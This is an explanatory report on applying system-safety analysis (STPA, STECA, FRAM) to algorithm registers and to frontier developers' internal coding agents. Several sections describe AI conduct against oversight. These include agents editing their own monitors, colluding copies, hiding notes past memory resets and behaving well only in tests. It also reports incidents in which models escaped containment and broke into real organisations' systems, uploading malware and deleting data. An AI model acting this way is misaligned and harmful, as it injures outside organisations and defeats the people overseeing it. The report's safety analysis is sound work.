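Two entries for Avola in the public Algorithm Register show what such registers can leave out, though they are not evidence about the study's anonymous city. Rotterdam's entry, *Rights of Rotterdam residents*, states in automatic English translation that "The chance of an error being made is small". It attributes wrong advice solely to incorrect information, overlooking the possibility that someone misinterpreted the law when writing the tool's rules. The Leiden region's entry, *Assess assistance application*, repeats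 these points in nearly the same words. Neither entry gives an error rate. A caseworker who believed either one would be in the position that the first scenario describes.

The Rotterdam entry also shows that an assessment listed in the register may not have been carried out. One field lists a human rights assessment, but according to another, the city will carry it out in the second quarter of 2024. The entry was last changed in July 2024, after that quarter had ended, and Avola had been in use there since June 2022.

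Auditors have found similar weaknesses elsewhere. Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026) reports on two studies by the central government's audit service. In one, auditors checked 37 register entries from ten national organisations. The impact assessment field was empty in two thirds of the entries, and outsiders could not follow a third of the entries. Five of the ten organisations had no process for registering algorithms they had bought. The other study covered eight organisations and found only two algorithms with measurable indicators that matched their purpose. Gemeente Utrecht's *Verantwoord omgaan met algoritmes* (2025) concluded that the city mostly did not follow up or monitor the risks of its algorithms.

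These findings make it more likely that the Avola gaps are common. They also show that auditors can find an empty field by reading the entries. STPA adds an account of how the empty field could affect a refused applicant and which official would need the missing information.

Even a register with little detail may help the organisation that keeps it. De Troya and colleagues cite Nieuwenhuizen's finding that filling one in can prompt officials to take stock of their algorithms and the risks involved.

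### The objection from the ombudsman's staff

The ombudsman's two employees doubted that a map of the system suited their work. They cared more about how a decision affects someone than about how the system works. One said their work was about "the human interest" and called the map "a completely different way of thinking." The other noted that the meeting between citizen and caseworker was the only human connection on the map.

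An arrow from caseworker to citizen in a control diagram can represent either a patient explanation or a refusal letter that the citizen can't understand. Both are the same control action, and an analyst who checks only whether the decision was correct would treat them alike.

De Troya and colleagues largely accept the objection. They agree that system maps cannot tell the human story and are unlikely to address affected citizens' concerns, but they argue that mapping is worthwhile apart from the STPA that follows. It gave participants a reason to question each other and the researchers, who then had to reconsider their own assumptions, including whether mapping was useful to an ombudsman. De Troya and colleagues also argue that mapping is political because the choice of what to put in a register reflects who has power and expertise, so people should ask who has a say in what the city documents.

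The same question applies to the researchers' own study, in which they drew the first map, merged the six later ones and chose the losses. They could have answered it better by asking the ombudsman's staff to describe several real complaints and starting the STPA from those. The list of losses can include the human interest.

Amsterdam tried another kind of participation with Slimme Check, an algorithm for assessing welfare applications. According to the research site openresearch.amsterdam, a council representing the people most affected raised concerns about bias and the use of personal data, and identified variables that might lead to discrimination. The developers made changes before a pilot in 2023. The pilot did well on the chosen measures, but the city council shared some of the same concerns, and the city ended the project.

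In Amsterdam, outsiders' advice led to changes in the system, apparently without anyone needing a control structure. The Avola study cannot show that advice had this effect. The timing probably mattered more than the method. Amsterdam asked for advice before the pilot and had politicians who could stop the project, whereas Avola was already in use.

### What public professionals leave out

In a broader study, Delfos, Zuiderwijk and colleagues had already examined whether Dutch officials think about algorithms in the way system safety recommends. For *Integral system safety for machine learning in the public sector* (2024), they interviewed 12 professionals from ten public organisations. Half worked for organisations that used machine learning and half for agencies that supervised it. The researchers asked about risks and ways to reduce them, then compared the answers with Leveson's 2011 book.

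The interviewees described five kinds of risk: complicated organisations, weak safety culture, lack of knowledge, poor data or algorithms, and systems too complex to understand. In one case, a citizen kept receiving wrong decisions because two organisations interpreted the same data differently. They discovered this only when everyone involved met. One interviewee warned that shared responsibility leads people to think "it will probably be all right". Several criticised checklists, saying they can lead people to tick boxes and stop thinking about safety.

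Delfos and colleagues found four elements of system safety missing or underemphasised in these accounts:

- explicit safety goals and constraints
- attention to wider causes when designing a system, such as the practices that put bias into the data
- a worked-out control structure
- the tendency of systems to drift towards higher risk

The Avola study illustrates three of them. The city had set no measurable limit on errors, the researchers had to piece together the control structure, and the civil society staff could not tell whether the assessments applied to the current version.

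However, the absence of a topic from an interview is weak evidence, particularly when nobody asked about it, because an organisation may have a clear safety goal that its data scientist does not mention. *Requirements Nobody Wrote Down* (2026), a 15-month study of a public-sector machine-learning project, found that the requirements existed but nobody had recorded them. If this is common, an STPA team may be able to recover a public body's safety goals through interviews, but an analyst who works only from a register will miss them.

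Delfos and colleagues also treat the interviews as support for their hypothesis that systems theory is the best way to understand these systems. The support is weak because the theory is so broad, and they accept that their reasoning cannot show that systems theory is the best or only approach.

Delfos and colleagues' most useful argument for judging registers is that citizens cannot realistically be expected to act as controllers. Some interviewees described citizens in this role, able to hold the government to account once they had enough information, but a controller has to know the goal, be able to act, understand how the system works and observe its state.

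The Avola study's partial answer is to design registers for ombudsmen, journalists and civil society organisations as well. An ombudsman knows the goal and can investigate, so the last two conditions are the main obstacles, and better records could help meet them. Civil society organisations have the expertise but no formal authority over the city, so they must persuade someone who has that authority.

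The interviews also suggest how this remedy could fail. One data scientist said that the organisations that try hardest to be transparent are punished most. If a city had to publish its error rate and its neighbours did not, its staff might define errors narrowly or stop looking for them. The published rate would then fall without any improvement in the tool. Giving the ombudsman detailed figures before publishing a summary might reduce that pressure, but neither study tested this.

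### One city and a rule engine

Avola is simpler than the systems in most debates about AI. Lawyers can read its rules, and it isn't trained on data, so retraining cannot change its behaviour. Most of the gaps in the four scenarios concern records, complaints and the division of duties, and a city could have them with any software. But a learned model would add hazards that this study did not have to consider, such as the feedback loop in the childcare scandal, where past suspicion became training data. *Understanding the affordances and constraints of explainable AI* comes closer to that problem. It used system safety analysis on an opaque model that a major Dutch city had used to try to detect welfare fraud, and identified five types of hazard that could have resulted.

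Dobbe co-wrote both welfare STPAs, the interview study and the PHASE guideline, so the agreement among them is less independent than the number of papers suggests. No second team analysed Avola without STPA or without the outside participants. The researchers write that the register alone would not have revealed the scenarios. This is credible, but they had also read the internal assessment, and the finding about error metrics came from that document, not from the workshops.

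There is no evidence yet that the city changed its register, started counting Avola's errors or altered its complaints procedure. The national government has acted on registers for other reasons. In 2025 the interior ministry decided not to make registering algorithms a legal duty for the time being. In July 2026 the government told parliament, in DG Digitaliseringsbeleid Samenleving en Overheid's *Brief moties, toezeggingen en rapporten digitalisering* (2026), that the depth of human rights assessments varied widely. It also repeated that, by the end of the year, national bodies would register the algorithms they use to select people for checks.

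Anyone who starts from a register can examine only what is in it. *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (Dagblad010, 5 December 2026) reported that the national benefits agency was still using an unregistered algorithm that the country's audit office had criticised in May 2025. The algorithm finds parents who may need help to avoid large repayments. The auditors were concerned that staff who look for abuse could read the notes of colleagues who help these parents.

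From December 2027, EU law will require public bodies to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use certain high-risk AI systems, according to Gemeente.nu's *FRIA voor AI-systemen komt eraan* (2026). The duty may not cover Avola, which Rotterdam and the Leiden region both register as an "impactful algorithm", a separate category from high-risk AI.

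## Internal use of AI agents at a frontier developer

A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. Its staff are usually the first to use a new model, often as a *coding agent*. An engineer describes a task, and the agent reads the company's code, writes changes and runs commands, sometimes for hours. Some of this code trains and tests later models, so a bad change can weaken the checks meant to catch it.

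The large developers publish *safety frameworks*, which set out their capability thresholds and what they will do when a model reaches one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, lists what the frameworks have in common, including conditions for halting development, a timetable for testing, internal and external oversight, and a procedure for updates. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

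A safety framework describes how a company intends to control a risky process, so an analyst can examine it with STECA. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues did this in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (June 2026), applying STECA, STPA and a third method to a generic developer whose engineers use coding agents. They focused more on people losing control of the company's own code and computers, whereas Mylius's 2025 STPA of a frontier AI scenario had concentrated on the loss of a company's proprietary information.

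They define *loss of control* as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes AI makes inside the company in time to prevent serious harm. This definition does not depend on what the agent is trying to do. If reviewers fell weeks behind and the unread changes could do serious harm, the company would have lost control even if the agent behaved well.

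The study lists six losses from the point of view of the developer and its executives, including loss of revenue, reputation and control. Harm to the public counts only if it affects the company, for example through legal liability. Carlucci and colleagues chose this boundary to keep the analysis manageable, but acknowledge that society is a separate stakeholder with more to lose. A regulator could reuse much of their map but would have to start from a different list of losses.

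### Duties without a name

STECA starts from a written description that engineers call a *concept of operations*. No frontier developer publishes one, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote their own by combining the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, the companies' reports on particular models, and laws already in force.

The researchers first turned the description into a table of 21 control relationships, each with a controller, a command, a controlled process and a feedback channel. The 15 controllers were six human roles, five AI programs and four pieces of infrastructure. For each entry, the researchers recorded whether the source documents stated it, implied it or left it out. They assumed that the developer followed standard industry practice but did not guess at missing parts of its governance. They then compared the requirements that followed from the table with outside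 research, press investigations and whistleblowers' accounts. They marked each requirement as evidenced, violated or unknown, and turned every unknown into a request for disclosure.

The first pass produced about 50 findings on completeness and consistency. The companies had published a lot about how they monitor agents and review their code. In these areas, most of the findings concern whether a known arrangement is good enough. For example, one is whether human review about 30 minutes after the agent finishes is soon enough for an agent that acts in seconds.

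The companies had published much less about who is in charge. Four control actions had no named executor:

- keeping the policy on what the model may access up to date
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use, and writing the quarterly summaries that California requires
- pausing or restricting a model, or moving its work to a weaker trusted model or to people
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

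The technical safeguards had a related gap. The documents describe access controls, limits on commands, automated tests of security-relevant code, and *sandboxes* (closed environments for running programs), but they don't identify who writes the rules that these safeguards enforce. Code reviewers look at one change at a time, so they may approve many small exceptions without anyone seeing how far the rules have loosened.

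In the last pattern, a senior safety executive may authorise temporary internal use of a model before its audit is complete, but the researchers found no named counterpart who can narrow that use again.

This finding applies only to pulling back a model that is already in use when confidence in it has fallen. The study names no controller for that decision, but its table shows the same executive making scaling decisions, which include whether to "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment. The gap is still important, since a company may learn most about a model after its staff start using it.

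Another difficulty is that the developer is a composite, with an executive role taken from Anthropic's policy and a 30-minute review time from OpenAI's. A gap in the composite may not exist at either company, and the analysis may miss a real gap at one company because another company's document fills it. Carlucci and colleagues present their findings as illustrations, not as claims about any particular company. Applying STECA to each company's documents separately would give findings that the company could confirm or correct.

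They also accept that a company may have assigned these duties without saying so publicly. The gaps in NASA's plan were stronger evidence because the plan was meant to describe the whole safety authority, whereas a public framework deliberately leaves out a lot. These omissions matter most for the duties that California law imposes, because outsiders ought to be able to check who performs them.

### A stop order that comes too late

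For the STPA, Carlucci and colleagues drew a much smaller map with three controllers: a software engineer, the company's safety and security oversight staff, and the agent. The controlled process at the bottom is the company's code.

Both the engineer and the oversight staff can order a running agent to stop. The oversight staff may act unsafely in three ways: they may let an agent that is producing harmful output keep running, stop it only after the harm is done, or stop an agent that is working normally. The method's fourth category, wrong duration, does not apply because the order takes effect once.

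The study gives two main reasons why staff might stop an agent too late. In one, they know they should stop it, but the company's decision procedure takes too long. In the other, the warning is delayed in a queue or lost before it reaches them. Neither requires a component to break. A faster alarm would help only with the second problem. Fixing the first requires a rule that lets someone act without waiting for approval.

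In other scenarios, staff might not give the order at all. Two groups can stop the agent, so each may leave it to the other. Giving the order interrupts colleagues' work, which may count against the person who gives it, and a false alarm can make people less willing to obey the next order. Stopping an agent halfway through a series of changes can also leave the code broken, so staff need a safe way to stop the work as well as permission to do so. The invented inspectorate had a similar problem with shutting down a plant whose full tanks still needed cooling.

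Carlucci and colleagues trace the late stop to the hazard that safeguards do not match the model's actual abilities or independence. The late stop seems to fit better with another of their eight hazards, that the agent works faster than the oversight staff can detect a problem and intervene, but their table does not make that connection. The choice affects the remedy, because the first hazard requires the company to strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model, while the second requires it to slow the agent down or hold back its output until oversight catches up. The second remedy deals with a late stop more directly.

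Three months after the study, OpenAI was late to stop a real training run. On 20 September 2026, a research model reached an outside service from a restricted training environment. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and someone stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours later. Detection accounted for only a small part of the total time, which was up to 2 hours and 48 minutes.

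The failed shutdown is a loss scenario in which a correct command has no effect. This failure does not explain why the manual stop took so long. The staff may not have known that the run was still going (missing feedback), or may have been unsure who should end it (a slow procedure), so both of the study's explanations are plausible here.

In November, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a new way of stopping the company's models, using a central system that tracks the jobs running them across its research computers. The system, also called Control Room, halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job. If the system itself goes down, the models' output stops too. Leveson's rule for the high-voltage door follows the same principle.

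With the September timings, someone who decided to stop the run as soon as they acknowledged the alert would have ended it in under 19 minutes. The 35 seconds cover only the time after the decision, not the 18 minutes before the alert was acknowledged or any time spent deciding. OpenAI has addressed part of this delay through automation. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reported that a job now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. The September run also had an automatic shutdown, so the company needs to test the new one regularly and still have a person ready to act if it fails.

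The incident suggests that the study's example was well chosen, but the study gave no basis for prioritizing this problem over others. The researchers used a language model to generate about 250 loss scenarios, verified them, and then used a second instance of the model to group them into about 30 types. They chose not to rank the types because a ranking would require incident records and other data that developers do not publish. They describe the types as candidates, not a complete list, since the language model may have influenced which scenarios they considered.

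### Safeguards that weaken together

Carlucci and colleagues used STPA to examine which commands could be unsafe. To examine whether a company could lose control while everyone did their job normally, they used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel set out in a 2012 book.

In FRAM, the analyst describes a system as a set of activities, called functions, and asks how the result of each one normally varies. For example, a code review may be careful or hurried, early or late. The analyst then traces how the functions depend on each other and asks what happens if several are near the worse end of their normal range at once. An accident that comes from such a combination is called *resonance*.

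The study describes six functions. Engineers give the agent tasks, the agent writes and runs code, reviewers and automated tests decide what to accept, and monitors watch what the agent does. The other two functions provide the computing infrastructure and set the policies. The policy function affects the first four by setting the engineers' standards, the agent's permissions, the review requirements and the alert thresholds.

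The study's main finding from FRAM is that safeguards can weaken together through ordinary adjustments. Over several months, managers grant exceptions so that people can finish their work, and staff remove a monitoring rule that has never caught anything. The review requirements stay the same while the amount of code grows. Each decision is reasonable on its own, but they all reduce the margin of safety because they respond to the same pressures, mainly to work faster and have fewer false alarms.

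Suppose three checks each miss one bad change in ten. If their misses are independent, one bad change in a thousand gets past all three, but if they all come to miss the same changes, one in ten does. Each check still catches 90% of bad changes, so a manager who tests them one at a time would see no decline.

The other patterns concern timing and independent feedback. When a company upgrades its model, the agent's behaviour changes immediately, but the monitoring may still be set up for the old model. Much of the monitoring also happens after the agent's session ends, so a reviewer may accept a change before the monitor's assessment arrives. Reviewers usually read the agent's explanation along with its code, which makes their judgement less independent. Over time, the agent's work also becomes part of the code and tests that people use to judge its later work.

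The researchers may not have needed a new method to find the drift. The MIT team had used system dynamics to study a similar decline at NASA, and the new study's STPA includes scenarios in which people trust the agent too much or get used to warnings. The STPA may have missed the shared cause because its map left out the leaders who set the policies. An analyst who added them might have found that cause without FRAM, although FRAM makes the connection easy to see.

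FRAM is also meant for studying how people actually work, which requires watching them. Carlucci and colleagues had only public documents, so they analysed how the companies intend the work to happen. They did not check whether any of the patterns occurs in practice. They report dropping two other patterns, one because it was unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed and the other because it was ordinary software quality management.

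OpenAI's changes in August 2026 provide some evidence that policy affects several safeguards at once, though here one company-wide decision tightened them rather than loosening them. SecurityWeek reported that OpenAI strengthened its sandboxes, redrew its network boundaries and introduced new monitoring after a security incident involving another AI company, Hugging Face. These changes fit the study's point that the safeguards depend on the same people, but they do not show that the safeguards had loosened together before the incident.

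### What OpenAI's later documents settle

OpenAI restricted its own AI work twice in the months after the study. In August it paused some training after concluding that an unreleased model, Astra, presented a "Critical" cybersecurity risk. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had committed to a pause at that level in its Preparedness Framework, and that this was the first time it had paused parts of its development for safety reasons. After the September incident, OpenAI suspended the training and evaluation of its most capable models and stopped running them with tools. This suspension came closer to the power that the study found missing, because it restricted what staff could do with existing models.

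OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes separate safeguards for research, use by staff and public release. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. The review before staff use is relevant because the study had found that someone had the power to allow such use before an audit was complete.

OpenAI has also begun work on *safety cases*, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a risk is acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because the company does not yet know how to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. STPA could help by listing the ways control might fail, each of which the safety case would have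 to address.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which appeared in May 2026, just before the study, is not among the study's sources. It explains how the company meets its duties in California and the European Union. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the framework names the subsidiary responsible for each law and refers to an incident response plan that covers outside reporting.

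| Gap in the study | What OpenAI has made public | What an outsider would still want to know |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the rules on agents' access | Which executives can propose changes to the governance framework | Who writes the detailed rules that access controls and sandboxes enforce |
| Person who assesses the risk of internal use for California | The subsidiary responsible for complying with the law | Which official makes the assessment |
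| Power to pause or restrict a model in use | Two pauses in 2026 and a system for stopping jobs | Who may order a stop without asking anyone else |
| Person who reports incidents | An incident response plan | Who has to meet the deadline |
| Power to narrow an earlier approval | A review before each wider stage of use | Whether the reviewers can later withdraw their approval |

On paper, OpenAI has come closest to closing the gap over pausing a model, since it can pause one and has done so. It has done the least about who owns the access rules, the gap that would allow the gradual drift in the FRAM analysis. None of this shows that OpenAI acted because of the study, and the security incidents are a much more likely reason.

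### What outsiders would need to see

Carlucci and colleagues divide their proposals for disclosure into two kinds. Their STECA and STPA findings call for a fuller description of who controls what, which a company could publish once and keep up to date. Their FRAM findings call for regular measurements, because a description of a safeguard does not show whether it still works. They suggest reporting:

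- how much of the agents' work the company monitors
- how long it takes to intervene after an alert
- how much agent-written code there is for each reviewer, and how good a sample of the reviews is
- how many exceptions to the access rules exist, and how old they are

OpenAI gave the second of these figures for the September incident, so a company can publish it without obvious harm. But one bad case does not show how long an intervention usually takes, and the 35 seconds cover only the last part of the intervention. The number of exceptions has the same weakness as NASA's waiver count, because staff can change what they call an exception.

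Some of these figures could help an attacker, so the researchers propose two levels of disclosure. The public would see totals or edited figures in regular safety reports, while an auditor would get the full data in confidence. The auditor could be a national AI safety institute or a private body under contract.

Something like the second level already existed. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information for a trial assessment of the agents they used internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a single month, but a gradual loosening of safeguards would show up only in repeated measurements.

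At least one company has since given independent evaluators deeper access. For METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact their review, although it made no redactions. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. The six evaluators work in Anthropic's offices with its equipment. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that it can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

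A developer's power to redact an outside assessment can prevent readers from checking its reasoning. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, so readers at least know that evidence was withheld.

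This is roughly how the two levels are meant to work, with the evidence going to the auditor and the conclusions to the public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in July was low, but thinks it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A threshold triggers action only if the people in charge believe that a model has reached it, so an outside check on that belief is valuable.

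However, METR cannot order Anthropic to act on its findings. In STPA terms, METR provides feedback, while Anthropic retains the control actions. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to the people it evaluates, and has no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. It was written a month before Anthropic announced the detailed arrangement, which removed the veto but left METR in Anthropic's offices by invitation. The FDA's surveillance office was in a similar position when it could advise on drug safety but not overrule anyone, although, unlike METR, it was part of a government agency.

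OpenAI's board committee has a somewhat firmer basis. Fortune (2025) reported that regulators in California and Delaware made oversight by its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, a key part of their agreements to let the company restructure. Legislation could also give outside evaluators a firmer basis. OpenAI has supported two California bills, one on a general system for independent safety assessments and one on standards for AI auditors.

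### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, already covers internal use. According to Carlucci and colleagues, developers must publish a safety framework and assess the catastrophic risk from using their own models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must summarise these assessments every quarter and protect whistleblowers. They must also report safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent.

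The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also commits developers to evaluating and reducing systemic risks. Developers must prepare technical documentation for EU officials to review, according to CIO Dive. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which is meant to satisfy both sets of rules, applies to models the company has released and "in some cases" to models it uses internally.

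Neither set of rules appears to require a particular method for identifying hazards. Both specify what a developer must assess, but a developer could comply without drawing a control structure or asking how each command might go wrong. Carlucci and colleagues add that neither defines loss of control precisely enough for consistent oversight, and that general-purpose AI has no established risk management standard to compare their approach with.

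The deadlines also limit what a regulator can do with the information. The run in September lasted less than three hours after the problem began, so even a report within 24 hours would have arrived too late for a regulator to stop the run. Such reports can help the state change the rules or investigate a company afterwards, but any control that has to work within minutes must be inside the company.

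A STAMP model of the whole system, from the legislature down to the agent, would show which decisions each level has time to make. *The role of the STAMP model in the emergence of AI perils* (Chatzimichailidou, Dokas and Guo, 2024), a workshop presentation, proposes using STAMP to develop tools for holding organisations accountable for what their AI systems do. Its slides show a standard control loop and a general diagram of risk management in society, but they do not map any country's regulation of AI, and they leave open who the controller should be.

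Their most practical suggestion comes from the railways. European rules require rail companies to follow a common risk management process but do not specify which analytical techniques to use, and Chatzimichailidou had already helped introduce STPA into that process. The presentation proposes doing the same under the EU's AI law. A developer could also use STPA for its assessments in California without a change in the law, and include the control structure in its published framework.

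## Where AI strains the assumptions of the method

A developer that used STPA to assess the risk of losing control of its AI would first have to decide what losing control means. In the EU's Code of Practice, it means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The International AI Safety Report uses the term more narrowly, for AI that operates outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Some researchers picture an AI suddenly escaping from a laboratory, and others picture a society slowly becoming too dependent on AI to do without it.

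In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) tried to describe loss of control over AI in STAMP's terms. They count any violation of a safety constraint as a loss of control by whoever was responsible for enforcing it. By this definition, almost any accident involving AI is a loss of control, whether a chatbot issues refunds it shouldn't or a model copies itself onto someone else's servers. This gives safety managers and people who worry about human extinction a common vocabulary, but they can identify which cases are catastrophes only by referring to the analysis's list of losses.

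Researchers also disagree about whether losing control is harmful in itself or only because of what may follow. In STPA, the answer determines whether losing control counts as a loss or a hazard. Carlucci and colleagues list it as a loss, so anyone using their list has to prevent it even if nothing bad would follow.

### The loop and its weak points

Barrett and colleagues analysed the simplest possible control structure, in which people control a process that contains an AI. These people can change the AI's instructions, update it or switch it off, and they receive information about what it does. For each part of this loop, the researchers asked how an advanced AI could make it fail.

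| Part of the loop | How people could lose control |
|---|---|
| Decision rule | Nobody has set a constraint, or it is out of date. People depend on the AI too much to switch it off. They relax a rule after a quiet period, or decide too slowly. |
| Process model | People misjudge the AI's goals, or think it more or less capable than it is. The AI behaves well only during tests. Conditions change and nobody notices. |
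| Controlled process | The AI obeys only the commands that suit its own goals, or refuses one because it sees a danger that people have missed. |
| Commands and feedback | A command arrives late or not at all. The AI treats a genuine controller as an impostor, or gives false information about itself. |

Most of the first row could apply to any regulator, and the MIT team had already simulated a decline in NASA's safety work after a quiet period. The other rows are more specific to AI. The well-meant refusal is the hardest entry to resolve, because the STPA handbook accepts that a pilot should sometimes disobey air traffic control. Engineers who make an AI obey every command remove a possible safeguard, but if they let it refuse, its controllers may not be able to tell a good refusal from a bad one in time.

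Barrett and colleagues tried their list on an invented intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to find bomb threats in private chats. In one scenario, staff add a new keyword and the change unexpectedly makes the agent worse at detecting other threats. The researchers found the list straightforward to apply, but they had created both the list and the example, and they did not compare the list with another method. One of them, Sean Fillingham, also co-wrote the later study of coding agents, so the two papers are not fully independent.

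The simple structure also omits managers and regulators above the human controller, groups of AI agents, and AI that modifies its own training. STAMP was useful for studying institutions because it models layers of control, so this paper is better evidence about the lowest level of a control structure than about governance.

### A process model of something nobody fully understands

A controller needs a reasonably accurate process model, but developers do not fully understand how their AI systems work, and each release may have new abilities. Barrett and colleagues reply that people manage other people without understanding their brains, and that a chief executive can direct thousands of employees who together know far more than any one person. They accept that the comparison is imperfect because an AI may be much faster than people and able to deceive on a larger scale. Managers also have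 a lifetime's experience of people, whereas developers' experience with last year's system may be a poor guide to this year's.

The controller in Leveson's high-voltage door example can act safely without an accurate process model, because it cuts the power whenever it does not know that the door is closed. Mylius took a similar approach to an agent whose trustworthiness is unknown. In that scenario, the company has a weaker, trusted model check the agent's work and send suspicious results to a human auditor, so it does not have to decide whether the agent is honest.

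The drawback is that a company may restrict a harmless agent for a long time. The company also has to know roughly what the agent can do, because checks designed for a weak model may not contain a strong one. PHASE deals with this uncertainty by drawing boundaries around the work people control. This is sensible, but it does not establish how strong the boundaries must be.

### Speed

If an AI acts faster than people can respond, its controllers have to predict what it will do, and Barrett and colleagues expect those predictions to be poor. This makes it harder to deal with commands given at the wrong time or for the wrong duration, which are two of STPA's four categories of unsafe control action.

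Engineers have handled fast machines before by writing safety rules in advance. The software that protects an aircraft from a stuck engine, for example, follows such rules without waiting for the pilot. An AI company can do the same with a program that blocks an agent's forbidden actions, but this works only for dangers that someone can describe beforehand. It is fairly easy to write a rule against connecting to the internet, but much harder to write one against making a safety test slightly less thorough.

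### Controller and controlled process at once

An AI can control a process while people control the AI. STAMP can handle this in principle, just as it handles Congress controlling the FDA while the FDA controls drug companies. Rismani and colleagues treated a learned model as the controller in their analysis of the artificial pancreas. But Barrett and colleagues left AI controllers out of their detailed analysis, so their paper does not show how well the list works for such controllers.

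The harder problem is that a control structure is meant to be a hierarchy, with commands passing downwards. A coding agent that can edit its own monitoring software can also send commands upwards. In the scenario Mylius analysed, one of the monitors is a second copy of the untrusted agent, and the two copies might collude. An analyst can add arrows to the diagram for these possibilities, but if an agent can reach every box, the diagram no longer shows who controls whom. The most useful safety constraints will then specify which of those arrows to remove.

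### A system that works against its controllers

STPA was originally designed to prevent accidents, which involve no adversary searching for a case the analyst missed. Its defenders can answer that the method already assumes worst-case conditions and that STPA-Sec covers deliberate attacks.

Mylius shows that the steps can describe sabotage by an AI. The study builds on *AI control*, research on safeguards meant to work even if a model is trying to defeat them. Its examples of unsafe control actions include an audit that wrongly rates malicious code as trustworthy, and an agent that hides notes in a file store so they survive a memory reset.

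Describing sabotage is easier than preventing it. Even with STPA-Sec, the defenders in the drone exercise failed to anticipate just over half of the attacks. A capable opponent can also search for gaps in the defenders' analysis, and may exploit one that would rarely contribute to an accident. If an AI behaves well only during tests, its controllers need feedback that does not depend on its cooperation. STPA can show that this feedback is missing but cannot provide it.

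If a superintelligent AI were uncontrollable, no control structure would help. Barrett and colleagues reply that an analysis might at least show designers that they should not build it. STPA could show that a particular design lacks a necessary control, but not that every possible design lacks one. Barrett and colleagues call it an open question whether their framework applies to such systems, and say there can be no evidence yet.

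### When people disagree about the losses

The first step of STPA requires a list of losses, but governments, companies and the public may disagree about what AI puts at risk and how much of that risk to accept. Barrett and colleagues cite Arrow's impossibility theorem. It states that when people rank three or more options, no voting rule can turn every possible set of rankings into a consistent group ranking while meeting a few basic fairness conditions, one of which is that no single person always decides.

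STPA does not need a shared ranking, so the theorem is less of an obstacle than it sounds. One group can add a loss without anyone else giving theirs up, as when Leveson's team listed both harmful drugs and untreated patients. The conflict comes later, when one constraint requires a company to stop a model and another requires it to keep a service running. STPA can show where the constraints conflict, but someone with authority still has to choose between them.

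Leaving a group out of the analysis may do more damage than disagreement between groups. All six losses in Mylius's demonstration are losses to the AI company, including lost research productivity, reputation and money. Mylius notes that a full analysis might include other stakeholders, such as a country concerned about its national security. Under the six-loss list, a break-in at another company would count only if it brought the AI company fines or bad publicity.

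### Tests that reached the real internet

In 2026 Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic published its assessment in September, covering four incidents, four models and seven test runs. In each run, the model had to break into a machine belonging to a fictional company and find a hidden piece of information. An outside firm, Irregular, had built the tests. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access.

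- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, a public library of code. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. It downloaded the company's user data and deleted records.
- An unreleased research model lost contact with its target and broke into a stranger's system. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company.
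- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the task. The command to do so did not work, so it went on and broke into an outside system.

Anthropic did not present its findings in STPA terms, so the interpretation here is the author's own. The loss is harm to outside organisations, and the hazard is that a model attempting an attack can reach systems that are not part of the test.

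| Controller | Its process model | What was true | Missing feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff at Anthropic and Irregular | The tests had no internet access | The internet was open | A check of every connection before the run |
| Anthropic staff responsible for the tests | The models were attacking only test machines | Some were attacking real organisations | Live monitoring of the runs |
| Mythos 5 and the research model | The systems they reached were simulated | The systems were real | A clear statement that they had left the test |
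| Opus 4.7 | The real company was part of the exercise | It had not agreed to take part | A list of permitted targets |

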